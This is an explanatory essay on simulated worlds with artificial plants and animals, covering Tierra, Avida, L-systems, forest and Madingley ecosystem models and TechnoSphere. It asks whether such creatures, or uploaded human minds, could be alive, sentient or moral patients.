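# Simulated Worlds with Artificial Plants and Animals, and What They Mean for Uploaded Minds

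## Simulated worlds, uploaded minds and moral patients: the basic ideas

A simulated world is a program that keeps track of an environment and the things in it and updates them step by step. Since the early 1990s, programmers have filled such worlds with plants that grow and animals that feed and die. Some researchers think people might one day live in them too, as copies of their minds running on a computer. Such a person, walking in a simulated wood, might accidentally tread on a simulated dog's paw and hear it yelp.

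The yelp is weak evidence that the dog is in pain, because a programmer can write a line or two of code that plays a recorded yelp whenever a foot touches the paw, and nobody thinks a recording is in pain. The dog is hurt only if some process in the computer belongs to the dog rather than to the sound system, that process amounts to a feeling, and the feeling is a bad one. Anyone with access to the code can find out which processes are running, but whether a running program could ever feel anything is an open philosophical question.

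### State, rule and step

Every simulated world has a state, an update rule and a time step. The state is the full list of facts the computer stores at a given moment, such as where a dog is, how fast it is moving, how hungry it is and how wet the soil is under the trees. The update rule turns one state into the next, and the time step is the amount of simulated time between them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write this as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this equation, x(t) is the state at step t, I is the input from outside, and f is the update rule. A second function, g, produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)), which is what an observer can see and hear. If the dog feels pain, we would have to look for it in x and f, or in the hardware that runs them, because O contains only outward signs such as a yelp.

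The steps must be shorter for some purposes than for others. Thirty images a second are enough for a moving picture, while realistic touch may need a thousand or more updates a second. Simulated time does not have to match real time. If the computer is slow, the walker, the dog and the wood all slow down together, so nothing looks different from inside the simulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes behind them. A model of a dog's brain, for example, simulates the brain if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the real ones, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if its update rule is also the same, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Real brains probably can't be emulated this strictly, because as few as three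 neurons can behave chaotically. Tiny differences at the start then grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A brain emulation is thus a program meant to reproduce what a particular nervous system does by copying its parts and their connections in enough detail to preserve their function.

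### What uploading would take

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer by scanning the brain and running a working copy of it. An upload is a person who exists as such a copy. Nobody has come close to making one, but the intended route is fairly clear. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in living brains. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections that are often tens of nanometres thick, image each section with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from one section to the next using software and human proofreaders. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Modellers then write equations for each neuron, use the recordings to set properties the map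 doesn't show, such as how readily a cell fires, and run the resulting model.

In 2025 complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the same resolution measured about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data for a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes). Even a successful copy would leave open whether it has experiences and whether it is the same person as the original, two questions that Sandberg and Bostrom list and then set aside. The example of the walker in the wood assumes that the answer to both is yes.

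A brain works in a loop with a body and an environment, so Sandberg and Bostrom's design for an uploaded mind includes separate programs to simulate the other two. When the uploaded person decides to take a step, the emulated brain sends out motor signals, which a body simulator turns into muscle contractions. An environment simulator works out where the foot lands and on what surface, and the body simulator passes the resulting forces on the skin back to the brain as nerve signals. A robot body in the physical world could replace the simulated one. Without either body, the emulation might work for a short while, but experiments on human volunteers in the 1960s suggest that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

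Sandberg and Bostrom call a simulated world adequate if it supplies enough input for the emulated brain to function, and they think ordinary game engines may already do this. A convincing world is one that the upload could not easily tell from reality, if at all, and it might be necessary for an upload's long-term mental health. Even a convincing world would need far less computing power than the brain itself. They estimate several hundred trillion operations a second to satisfy all the senses, compared with a billion billion for a human brain modelled as a network of simple spiking neurons.

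To be "convincing", though, a simulated world only has to satisfy the upload's senses, and nothing the upload meets needs to have an inner life. A dog that looks right, sounds right and has warm fur is convincing even if it has no experiences.

### Three ways to make a dog

A programmer can write a creature's rules by hand or let them evolve through random variation and selection. The rules evolved in Tierra, a simulated world of the early 1990s inhabited by short self-copying programs. A digital organism is a program that copies itself, varies and competes inside a simulated world. Artificial life is the study of life-like processes through software, robots or chemistry.

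Another way is to copy a nervous system. Researchers have done this, with many simplifications, for the fruit fly. They used its connectome to build whole-brain models that predict how the circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

The remaining way is to train a model on data. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

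The same goes for dogs. A simulated dog run by a network trained on thousands of hours of dog videos would yelp when someone trod on its paw because the dogs in the videos did so. It might well be more lifelike than a dog built from a half-finished connectome, but it would still be a puppet animal, meaning a simulated animal that shows animal behaviour with no model of an animal's nervous system behind it. A dog whose behaviour came entirely from a handwritten script would also be a puppet animal. In practice the methods overlap, since even a copied nervous system needs recorded data to set its parameters, so it helps to ask which method produced each part of a particular creature.

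### One oak at three levels of detail

Level of detail is how finely a simulation represents a thing. At the coarsest level, a program might represent an oak as one number, such as its weight in tonnes, and add a little every year according to the rainfall. A finer program gives the oak a trunk, branches and leaves, so that leaves in the sun make sugar and branches in deep shade die back. An even finer program simulates the oak's cells and the water and sugars passing between them. All three oaks might weigh the same after a century, but a botanist could watch the tissue close over a wound cell by cell only in the third.

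Simulating a brain in more detail takes more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. They estimate that simulating a human brain at the level of spiking neurons, in steps of a thousandth of a second, would take 10^18 operations a second, while following single molecules would take 10^43. Modellers therefore want the coarsest level that still gives the right behaviour. Whether a given level will do depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An engineer can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, because the small-scale events average out, but in a turbulent fluid they don't, so a forecast that leaves them out will be wrong.

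Nobody knows where the brain's cut-off lies, or whether it has one. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry of small compartments within cells. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved, and add that most existing models omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. This omission matters for questions about pain because neuromodulation affects mood and consciousness.

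A single world can also mix levels of detail. In a simulated wood, a distant hillside may be just one number for leaf cover, while a nearby oak has a structure of branches and leaves. The brain of a person walking there may be simulated as a network of billions of neurons, while a dog runs on a few hundred lines of script. We can't infer anything about the dog from how real the wood looks or from the walker being conscious.

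### Who can be wronged

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from consciousness, which includes any subjective experience, even a neutral one. They also distinguish pain from nociception, the body's processing of harmful stimuli, which can happen without felt pain. Nociception is easy to program. Sandberg and Bostrom propose giving an upload's simulated body receptors that respond to excessive force or heat, and a programmer could put the same receptors in the dog's paw and connect them to the yelp. That would make the dog a more elaborate puppet, but would not by itself show that it felt anything.

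A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake, so that others can wrong it. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, explains the idea with a small pyramid of pebbles. Someone who kicks it over may wrong the person who built it but cannot wrong the pebbles. Kicking a dog, by contrast, is wrong even if the owner dislikes dogs and has given permission, because it harms the dog.

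Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient. The most widely accepted basis is sentience, and Peter Singer and Tom Regan, the best-known philosophical defenders of animals, both base their arguments on sentience or capacities close to it. Long and colleagues find it very plausible that sentience is enough to make something a moral patient, since pleasure and pain matter directly to whoever feels them.

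Others base moral status on agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. The most famous of them, Immanuel Kant, required a demanding kind of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, he grounded dignity in the capacity to set ends by reasoning, which excludes every kind of dog. Kant still opposed cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat one another, and that reason could extend to a puppet dog. Delon, in *Agential value*, defends a less demanding version, on which agency without sentience can be a source of welfare and moral status, and credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with the only earlier detailed treatment. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, though they do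 not think any current system has either.

The most inclusive of these grounds is being alive. The environmental philosophers Paul Taylor and Arne Naess hold that anything with a good of its own that others can advance or damage has some moral status, which includes real oaks. Whether this view could also include a simulated oak depends on whether a program can be alive.

For anyone who bases moral status on sentience, it matters what kinds of things can have minds. Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised and what its states do, not on what it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold a closely related thesis in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, and on their view a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

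One rival is the biological view, which holds that consciousness depends on the particular causal powers of living brains. Its best-known defender is the philosopher John Searle. If this view is right, a program could copy every signal in a dog's brain without producing any pain.

According to integrated information theory, the other main rival, consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure and on how unified that structure is. If so, a dog and a computer emulating it could behave identically but differ completely in how conscious they are.

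### Four questions for any simulated creature

Simulated creatures can differ in what the computer computes for them. For the dog in the wood, it might track a position and run a script, or it might simulate the firing of every neuron in a copied brain. The two cases have little in common except that the dog yelps in both.

Every model leaves something out, and the omissions matter most when they involve whatever enables a real animal to feel.

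To find evidence that animals have feelings, scientists identify markers, meaning behaviours or patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious experience in humans, and then search for similar features in other species. For AI systems, Long and colleagues recommend giving less weight to behaviour and more to internal structure. The advice also suits simulated animals, because their behaviour is so easy to fake. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats it as easier to tell which systems look like moral patients than which ones actually are.

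Bostrom suggests that research on some digital creatures might follow something like the rules for animal experiments, which call for replacing animals where possible, using fewer of them, and reducing their suffering. Bostrom and Shulman would rule out creating digital minds that suffer for entertainment, but they would accept systems that mimic suffering and have no consciousness or capacity for welfare. Under that rule, a game designer could include unconscious simulated dogs that yelp when kicked, but not emulated dogs that would feel the kick.

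## Tierra: self-copying programs that evolved their own parasites

Tierra is a world of self-copying programs in a stretch of computer memory, with no scenery, weather or recognisable animals. Thomas Ray, a tropical biologist at the University of Delaware, built it to see whether evolution by natural selection could run inside a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he started it with a single handwritten program, whose descendants soon included parasites, hosts that resisted them, and programs that exploited the parasites in turn.

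### A habitat made of memory

Ray compared digital organisms, which use processor time to organise memory, to living things, which use energy from the sun to organise matter. The memory, which Ray called the soup, usually had room for 60,000 instructions. An instruction is one elementary operation, such as adding one to a number, and a creature is a string of instructions. Each creature has its own processor, with a pointer that marks the instruction to carry out next.

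All these processors exist only in software. Ray designed a computer with a language of only 32 instructions, and a real computer simulates it. Outside Tierra the creatures are just data, so they can't spread like a computer virus. The design also makes them more likely to survive a random change to their code, which would almost always break a program written in ordinary machine code.

Part of that hardiness comes from how the creatures locate code. In most machine code, a jump instruction gives the exact numerical address of its target, but Tierra uses patterns. Two of its instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed and serve only as markers. A jump followed by 0001 sends the pointer to the nearest 1110, the same pattern with 0s and 1s swapped. Ray borrowed the idea from the molecules in a cell, which drift until complementary surfaces meet.

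The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of them are markers. To reproduce, it searches for the markers at its own beginning (1111) and end (1110) and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then requests a memory block of that length. Its copy procedure, a stretch of code that starts with the marker 1100, copies the 80 instructions into the new block one at a time. A divide instruction then gives the copy its own processor. The first cycle takes 839 instructions, and later ones take 813 because the program doesn't measure itself again.

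The processors take turns, and Ray could set the length of each turn to favour long creatures, short ones or neither. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 copies of the ancestor fill 80% of the soup, and a routine that Ray called the reaper starts killing. It keeps the creatures in a queue, adding newborns at the bottom and killing whichever creature is at the top. A creature can move up a place when it makes an error, such as a jump to a pattern that isn't there, and down a place when it succeeds at one of two difficult instructions. Faulty creatures therefore tend to die young, though even sound ones become more likely to die as they age. The reaper kills a creature by taking away its processor and its claim to the memory, but the creature's instructions stay in the soup until something writes over them.

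Tierra also supplies mutations. It flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed, and it miscopies a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At the second rate, between one in 31 and one in 12 copies of the ancestor contain a copying error. A lineage spreads if its members leave more copies before the reaper kills them, without Ray having specified which variants were better.

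### How a parasite borrows its host's code

Only a block's owner can write to it, so creatures can't overwrite one another. But any creature can read and execute another's instructions.

Changing a single bit can start a line of parasites. If a mutation turns the third digit of the copy procedure's marker from 0 to 1, the marker becomes 1110, which marks the creature's end. The mutant stops at this false end when it measures itself, so it copies only its first 45 instructions, leaving its daughter without a copy procedure.

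The daughter can't reproduce on its own, but when it calls the copy procedure, the search for 1100 continues into the surrounding soup. If an ancestor's copy procedure lies within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the parasite's pointer jumps there, runs through the host's code and returns. The code copies whatever the parasite's processor specifies, which is the parasite. The host loses nothing directly, because the parasite uses its own processor time. But the parasite has only 45 instructions to copy, which gives it an advantage wherever conditions favour small creatures.

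That advantage shrinks as the parasites spread. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copy procedure, and their failed calls push them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover and the cycle begins again, much as with predators and prey.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour to run. Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Other hosts evolved into what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the hyper-parasite's code loads its own location and length into the parasite's processor. The pointer never returns to the parasite's own code, and the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

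Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a soup full of close relatives. In these conditions, 61-instruction creatures evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each needed its neighbour to pass the pointer along. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between the neighbours and captured the pointer as it passed.

Ray programmed none of these relationships, and some of them shaped the whole community. In one experiment, he turned off mutation and ran hosts of 20 different sizes together. Eight sizes survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

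Ray acknowledges in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra always settles into permanent stasis after a long period of rich evolution. This happens because creatures in so simple a world need only copy themselves quickly, and small programs do that best. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reported in 1992 that one descendant had only 22 instructions and reproduced nearly six times as fast as the ancestor.

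### Avida and the evolution of a harder task

Avida, a later program of the same kind, rewards digital organisms for doing more than copying themselves. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution can produce an ability that depends on many parts working together.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but do nothing else. A creature could speed up its processor by reading in 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logical operation on them. The team rewarded nine operations. The easiest doubled a creature's speed, and the hardest, EQU (for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The creatures' language has only one logical instruction, nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise,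 so EQU takes at least five nand operations.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The team traced the winning line in one of these and found that EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. That change altered a single instruction, but EQU depended on 35 of the creature's 60 instructions, and 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler operations. The change just before it destroyed one of the simpler operations and cut the creature's fitness by more than half, but when the team reversed that earlier change, EQU disappeared.

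Lenski and colleagues then varied the rewards. When they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler operations, 124 of 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU, compared with 46% before, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations produced more genotypes on average. The team argues that rewarding intermediate steps did not rig the result, because Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate stages and an experiment without them would not test it.

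A "reward" in Avida is an increase in the speed of the creature's processor, not a feeling of pleasure. Nothing in the experiment requires the creature to register the change.

### A nature reserve on the internet

Ray hoped to get past Tierra's stasis by giving the creatures a larger and more varied world. By 1995 he was working at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) asked volunteers to run Tierra on thousands of connected computers, using whatever processor time the owners didn't need. Since most machines are idle at night, he imagined creatures migrating around the planet every day to stay on its dark side. They would have to sense and respond to conditions on other machines, which would finally give more complex creatures an advantage. Ray hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion,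 the burst of evolution that produced many of the main kinds of animal, which he dated to about 600 million years ago.

Ray also expected the reserve to yield useful software. He thought programmers could not design software that nobody had thought of yet, just as someone who had only seen algae could not have imagined corn, let alone bred algae into it. Naturalists would therefore explore the reserve, capture promising creatures and breed them. Companies would sell the domesticated versions after "neutering" them so that they could not multiply on a customer's machine. Ray asked volunteers for a long-term commitment and described a shutdown as a local catastrophe for the creatures on that machine. But the aim, as with a rainforest reserve, was to protect diversity and the process that generates it, and the proposal includes no measures for the welfare of individual creatures.

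The network version did run, but on a much smaller scale. Three tests between November 1996 and January 1997 used about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe for a few days each. Ray seeded them with a handwritten creature that had two types of "cell", meaning processors that ran different parts of its code. One type copied the creature, and the other compared conditions on different machines to find the best place to send the offspring. In all three tests the comparing code decayed, and creatures that picked destinations at random took over.

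By 2000 Ray had reported that in later, more successful runs the sensing cells evolved into two types that split the work between them, making three types of cell in all. He took this as the first sign of the kind of increase in complexity he was looking for. But he pointed out that evolving programs had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information, and that nobody knew whether digital evolution could come anywhere near what organic evolution has achieved.

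Some recent work has made faster progress by using a language model to write the mutations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, the evolving programs use a language model to write software. The system picks a program from an archive, has it rewrite its own code, tests the new version and keeps it if it works. The best program's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. In Ray's terms, this is closer to breeding than to a wild reserve, because the researchers choose the test, whereas in Tierra survival depended mainly on the other creatures.

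### Is a self-copying program alive?

Ray counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. He wanted to synthesise life rather than simulate it, and he concluded from Tierra that creating life is rather easy. Christopher Langton, who coined the term "artificial life", had already made synthesising life the field's goal. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) quotes his hope for models so lifelike that they would become examples of life.

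Tierra may fail Ray's own test of open-ended evolution, because its evolution always comes to a halt. But the test may be too strict. Rennard notes a similar problem with the philosopher Mark Bedau's definition of life, which requires an unending capacity to adapt. A species that stopped evolving for a very long time would obviously still be alive.

Critics have a more basic objection. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that a simulation uses symbols to represent something else, whereas a realisation is a physical thing that performs the function itself. On this view, making a simulation more accurate doesn't turn it into a realisation. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the same point in 1994, writing that virtual life can no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot.

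This objection works better against some claims than others. A virtual fire burns nothing, but when a creature in Tierra copies itself, the computer's memory really does contain another copy. Errors in that copy pass to later ones, and some lineages die out. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, therefore call Tierra an instantiation of Darwinian evolution, and it is hard to see what is missing. It is less clear that everything that evolves is alive.

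The philosopher Elliott Sober compared the idea of living software with functionalism about the mind. If a mind depends on organisation rather than material, perhaps life does too. Rennard illustrates the idea with transport, which cars, planes and roller skates can all provide. But a simulated car takes nobody anywhere. A functionalist about life could likewise deny that Tierra's creatures are alive, if being alive involves doing something physical that they don't do. The corresponding objection to uploads is weaker if the mind's function is to process information, because a computer really does that.

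Metabolism is the most plausible candidate for that physical activity. Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguishes three senses of the word. The weakest requires only dependence on energy, so virtual creatures qualify because they exist physically in a computer's electronics. A stricter sense excludes them because they lack bodies, but includes some robots. The strictest excludes those robots too, because it requires an organism to budget its energy to produce and maintain its own body. Boden thinks life requires metabolism in this strictest sense. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, similarly requires chemical self-production in physical space. Tierra's creatures fall far short of this test. They use processor time to make copies, but the hardware preserves their instructions whether or not they do anything.

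Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, argue that some digital organisms are alive all the same. They define a living system as one with a boundary, a program that can change, an ability to react, adapt and regenerate, and an energy system that sustains it. They say that by this standard, a computer virus that loads itself whenever the machine starts is as alive as a bacterium. But they credit the virus with a metabolism because it uses electricity and processor time, which is metabolism only in Boden's weakest sense. Both sides could agree on everything these programs do and still disagree about what life requires, so more experiments with Tierra won't settle the question. Biology offers limited help because, as Rennard points out, all the life we know of comes from one planet.

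### Why even living programs probably feel nothing

If Ray is right and his creatures are as alive as bacteria, some philosophers would give them some moral standing for that reason alone. But hardly anyone thinks that bacteria feel pain. Words such as "parasite", "cheater" and "social" can make the creatures seem to have motives, but the words only describe whose code runs on whose processor.

We can list everything inside a Tierra creature, whereas we have to infer what is going on inside a dog from its behaviour and anatomy. The creature has a string of instructions, four stores that hold one number each, a stack with room for ten more, an error flag and a couple of pointers. The error flag is the nearest thing to a pain signal, because errors bring a creature closer to death. But the reaper, not the creature, keeps the queue and acts on the errors. The ancestor's code only copies itself,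 so it cannot learn from an error or avoid the next one.

Ray thought evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, so evolution could in principle add such abilities. In the original Tierra, however, selection mostly favoured shorter and faster programs. The network creatures did start with a simple sense. They divided each machine's speed by the number of creatures on it and kept the address with the highest result. The creatures that took over in the early tests had lost even this sense, which they did not need.

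## Artificial plants and computer models of whole ecosystems

Tierra's creatures evolved their own rules, but none of them resembled a plant. Programmers who want a fern for a film or a forest for a climate study write the growth rules by hand. The best-known method for a single plant comes from the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer, who published a mathematical theory of plant development in 1968.

### Growing a plant from a string of letters

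A Lindenmayer system, or L-system, stores a plant as a string of letters and has a rule for replacing each letter. *Graphical modeling using L-systems*, a chapter of the standard book on the subject, introduces the idea with two rules: A becomes AB, and B becomes A. The program replaces every letter in the string at once, because many cells in a plant may divide at the same time. Starting from a single A, five steps give these strings:

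| Step | String | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | AB | 2 |
| 2 | ABA | 3 |
| 3 | ABAAB | 5 |
| 4 | ABAABABA | 8 |
| 5 | ABAABABAABAAB | 13 |

From step 2 on, each string is the previous string followed by the one before it, so the lengths follow the Fibonacci sequence. A can represent a long cell that is ready to divide, and B a short cell that has to grow first. A slightly longer version of the rules, which also tracks which way each cell faces, models the thread-like colonies of the bacterium *Anabaena catenula*. The model leaves out the gradual growth between divisions.

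The program draws a string by reading its symbols as instructions to a pen. F draws a short line, + turns the pen left by a fixed angle, and − turns it right. Square brackets produce branches, because the program stores the pen's position and direction at an opening bracket and restores them at the closing bracket. For example, one rule replaces F with F[+F]F[−F]F, which draws a stem of three segments with one side branch on the left and one on the right. Each step applies the rule to every segment, including the side branches, so after five steps a single line has become 3,125 lines that look like a feathery weed.

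Every plant grown from these rules is identical, so a field of them looks artificial. The usual remedy is to add randomness. If the program chooses at random whether to grow both side branches, only the left one, or only the right one, the plants look like different specimens of the same invented species.

Rules can also depend on a letter's neighbours. Suppose an A becomes B if there is a B immediately to its left, and every B becomes A. The string BAAAA then turns into ABAAA, then AABAA, and so on. The string doesn't grow, but the B moves along it as a hormone might move up a stem. *A look at the visual modeling of plants using L-systems* describes further extensions that attach continuous quantities to the symbols and let the environment influence growth. A rule can then make a bud's opening depend on how much light reaches it.

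### How simulated trees compete for light

Forest modellers rarely model individual twigs, since they mainly want to know which trees grow and which die. FINN, the model in *Inferring processes within dynamic forest models using hybrid modeling* (2025), groups similar trees into cohorts and stores each cohort's trunk diameter, number of trees, species and identification number. Its update rule is C(t+1) = FINN(C(t), env(t), θ), where C is the list of cohorts, env is the environment and θ is a set of fixed parameters. This has the same form as Sandberg and Bostrom's equation for any simulated world. At each step the program deletes dead cohorts and adds new ones for young trees that have reached a minimum diameter.

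Trees compete mainly by shading one another. A common formula for the light that gets through a canopy is I = I₀e^(−kL), where I₀ is the light above the trees, L is the area of leaf over each square metre of ground, and k measures how strongly the leaves block light. If k is 0.5 and L is 3, a seedling under the canopy gets about 22% of full daylight. The model calculates how much sugar the seedling can make with that light and subtracts what it needs to stay alive. The rest is available for growth.

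Rules like these can reproduce how a forest changes over centuries. *Modelling herbivory impacts on vegetation structure and productivity* (Krause, Anthoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a vegetation model called LPJ-GUESS, in which grasses and other soft-stemmed plants usually colonise bare ground first. Fast-growing trees that need a lot of light follow, and slow-growing, shade-tolerant trees eventually replace them. Random disturbances clear a given patch about once a century, and the process starts again.

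### The Madingley model: all animals as cohorts

Unlike LPJ-GUESS, the Madingley model has its own animals, and it covers both land and sea. *Emergent Global Patterns of Ecosystem Structure and Function* (Harfoot, Newbold and colleagues, 2014) presents it as the first attempt to model the biology and behaviour of all individual organisms worldwide. However, it leaves out fresh water, corals, most microbes, animals that feed on dead matter, and human activity. The global version covers only the area between 65° north and 65° south, divided into cells of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, and usually moves forward a month at a time.

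Plants get very little detail. Each cell on land has one figure for the weight of its evergreen leaves and another for its deciduous leaves. Harfoot and colleagues chose these totals partly because an individual plant is hard to define.

Simulating every animal separately would take far too much computing power, so the model groups them into cohorts too. A cohort is a set of animals in the same cell with identical traits. Its record includes:

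- a functional group, such as warm-blooded plant-eaters on land
- body mass at birth and at maturity, which stay fixed
- the number of animals, the current body mass of each, and the mass each has stored for reproduction, all of which change

The record doesn't include a species, so a hare and a goose of the same weight could belong to the same cohort if their other traits matched.

Suppose a cohort has 1,000 young grazing animals weighing 20 kg each. Over a month, each one absorbs 3 kg of food and burns 2 kg to stay alive, so the program raises the body mass to 21 kg. In the same month, predators eat 30 of the animals and another 12 die of starvation or other causes, so the program lowers the number of animals to 958. Once the animals reach their adult mass, any surplus goes into the reproductive store instead. When the store is large enough, the program creates a separate cohort for the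 young, so births never increase the number of animals in the original cohort.

Other equations calculate these amounts. As food becomes more plentiful, the amount an animal eats follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. A predator is most likely to kill prey close to an ideal size for its own body. Starvation kills more animals the further their weight falls below the highest they have reached. Old age kills only adults, and a constant background death rate applies to all animals.

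If there are too many cohorts to handle, the program merges the most similar pairs. It converts the total weight of one cohort into an equivalent number of animals from the other. A hundred animals of 9 kg might therefore become ninety animals of 10 kg, which lowers the count by ten without any deaths.

### What the model got right and wrong

Harfoot and colleagues filled each cell with about 1,000 cohorts of random body sizes and let them interact. They ran ten 1,000-year simulations at each of four sites, in Uganda, England, the South Pacific and the North Atlantic. Plants, herbivores, omnivores and carnivores survived in all forty runs, and their totals settled into a stable pattern within a century.

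Some of the model's totals were close to those in nature. On land, its herbivores weighed 0.98% as much as its plants, compared with a median of 0.93% in field data. At the ocean sites, the ratio was 63% in the model and 52% in the field data. Nobody had programmed these ratios. The ratio was lower on land mainly because land plants put much of their growth into wood and other tissues that no herbivore in the model can eat.

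The model did worse with large herbivores. Their simulated total weight in Uganda was four to six times a field estimate. The model also produced too many animals for the amount of vegetation in forests, deserts and tundra, sometimes by orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that it mixes everything in a cell evenly, whereas a real forest has leaves that a deer can't reach and places where prey can hide. But field data are sparse, and people have killed many of the large animals, so errors in the model may not explain the whole discrepancy. In the North Atlantic, the simulated plankton fluctuated wildly, largely because the model's one-month time steps were too long for such short-lived organisms. Daily steps made the fluctuations much smaller.

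Researchers are still using and extending Madingley, which does not include species. *Species Richness and Speciation Rates for all Terrestrial Animals* (Fernandes, Hintzen and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's animal numbers with a theory of how species form, and estimates that there are between 1.03 and 2.92 million species of land animal.

In December 2025, Krause and colleagues published a model that links Madingley to LPJ-GUESS across Europe and Africa. Every month the vegetation model, LPJ-GUESS, sends Madingley the amount of leaves available, and Madingley returns the amount eaten. Adding animals cut the carbon stored in vegetation by 9.7% overall and by about 42% at one site in the northern conifer forests, where the growing season is too short for trees to replace lost leaves. Grass's share of leaf area there rose from 18% to 51%. The model still produced about ten times too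 many herbivores in productive regions and a hundred times too many in unproductive ones, although the amount they ate was roughly right.

Millard, Pili and colleagues (2026) argue in *Foundational AI could usher in a new era* that large neural networks could replace models with handwritten rules for much of this work. Such a network might predict how many deer live in a forest without keeping even cohort records.

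### Populations without individual animals

If a drought hits our 1,000 grazing animals, the program might reduce their number to 600 and their weight to 15 kg. Even if a real herd would have suffered exactly the same losses, the model contains no record of any one of the 400 animals that died, such as where it fell or how long it went hungry. A cohort is only a few numbers that apply to all its members at once. The Scientist's *Modeling All Life?* compares it to a shoal of fish, though a shoal is made of individual fish.

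Harfoot and colleagues call their approach individual-based because the equations describe what one animal eats, burns and stores. The program then applies the result to the whole cohort. *Predictive systems ecology* describes the cohorts as substitutes for individuals, and the lost detail as a trade-off for modelling such a large area.

The cohort itself loses weight when food runs short, so perhaps it could be harmed, but the model gives it no senses, memory or nervous system. The closest it comes to reacting is a rule that moves adult cohorts to another cell when they have lost too much weight, regardless of where the food is. Harfoot and colleagues list "intelligent behaviour", such as moving towards food, among the features they would like to add.

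Giving each animal its own record would not be enough to make it able to suffer. To find out how long animals live, Fernandes and colleagues ran a separate simulation with 1,000 individual adults for each combination of diet, size range and grid cell. Each adult's life in this simulation is a series of random draws. Every month the program uses Madingley's rates to determine whether the animal dies, how many young it has and whether it moves.

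In SimLife, a computer game Maxis released in 1992, players designed plants and animals by editing their genes and tried to build a self-sustaining ecosystem. They could also change the climate and the laws of physics.

The artist Jane Prophet and the computer scientist Gordon Selley launched TechnoSphere online in September 1995. Visitors assembled a herbivore or carnivore from a choice of heads, bodies, eyes and wheels. The creature lived in a shared landscape of 16 square kilometres, where it ate, fled, mated and died. Its maker received short emails about the main events of its life. Over 100,000 people made more than three million creatures. The creatures often gathered in groups, although nobody had written a rule for flocking.

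A TechnoSphere creature had a name, a family tree and a hunger level, and it could mate only when its hunger was at least half satisfied. An owner might well have been sad to get the email announcing its death. But its hunger was only a number that switched behaviour on and off, and the creature was still a puppet animal.

### Can we wrong a plant that feels nothing?

There is even less reason to think that the plants in these programs have feelings than that the animals do. But Paul Taylor bases moral status on having a good of one's own, so on his view a plant can be wronged even if it has no feelings.

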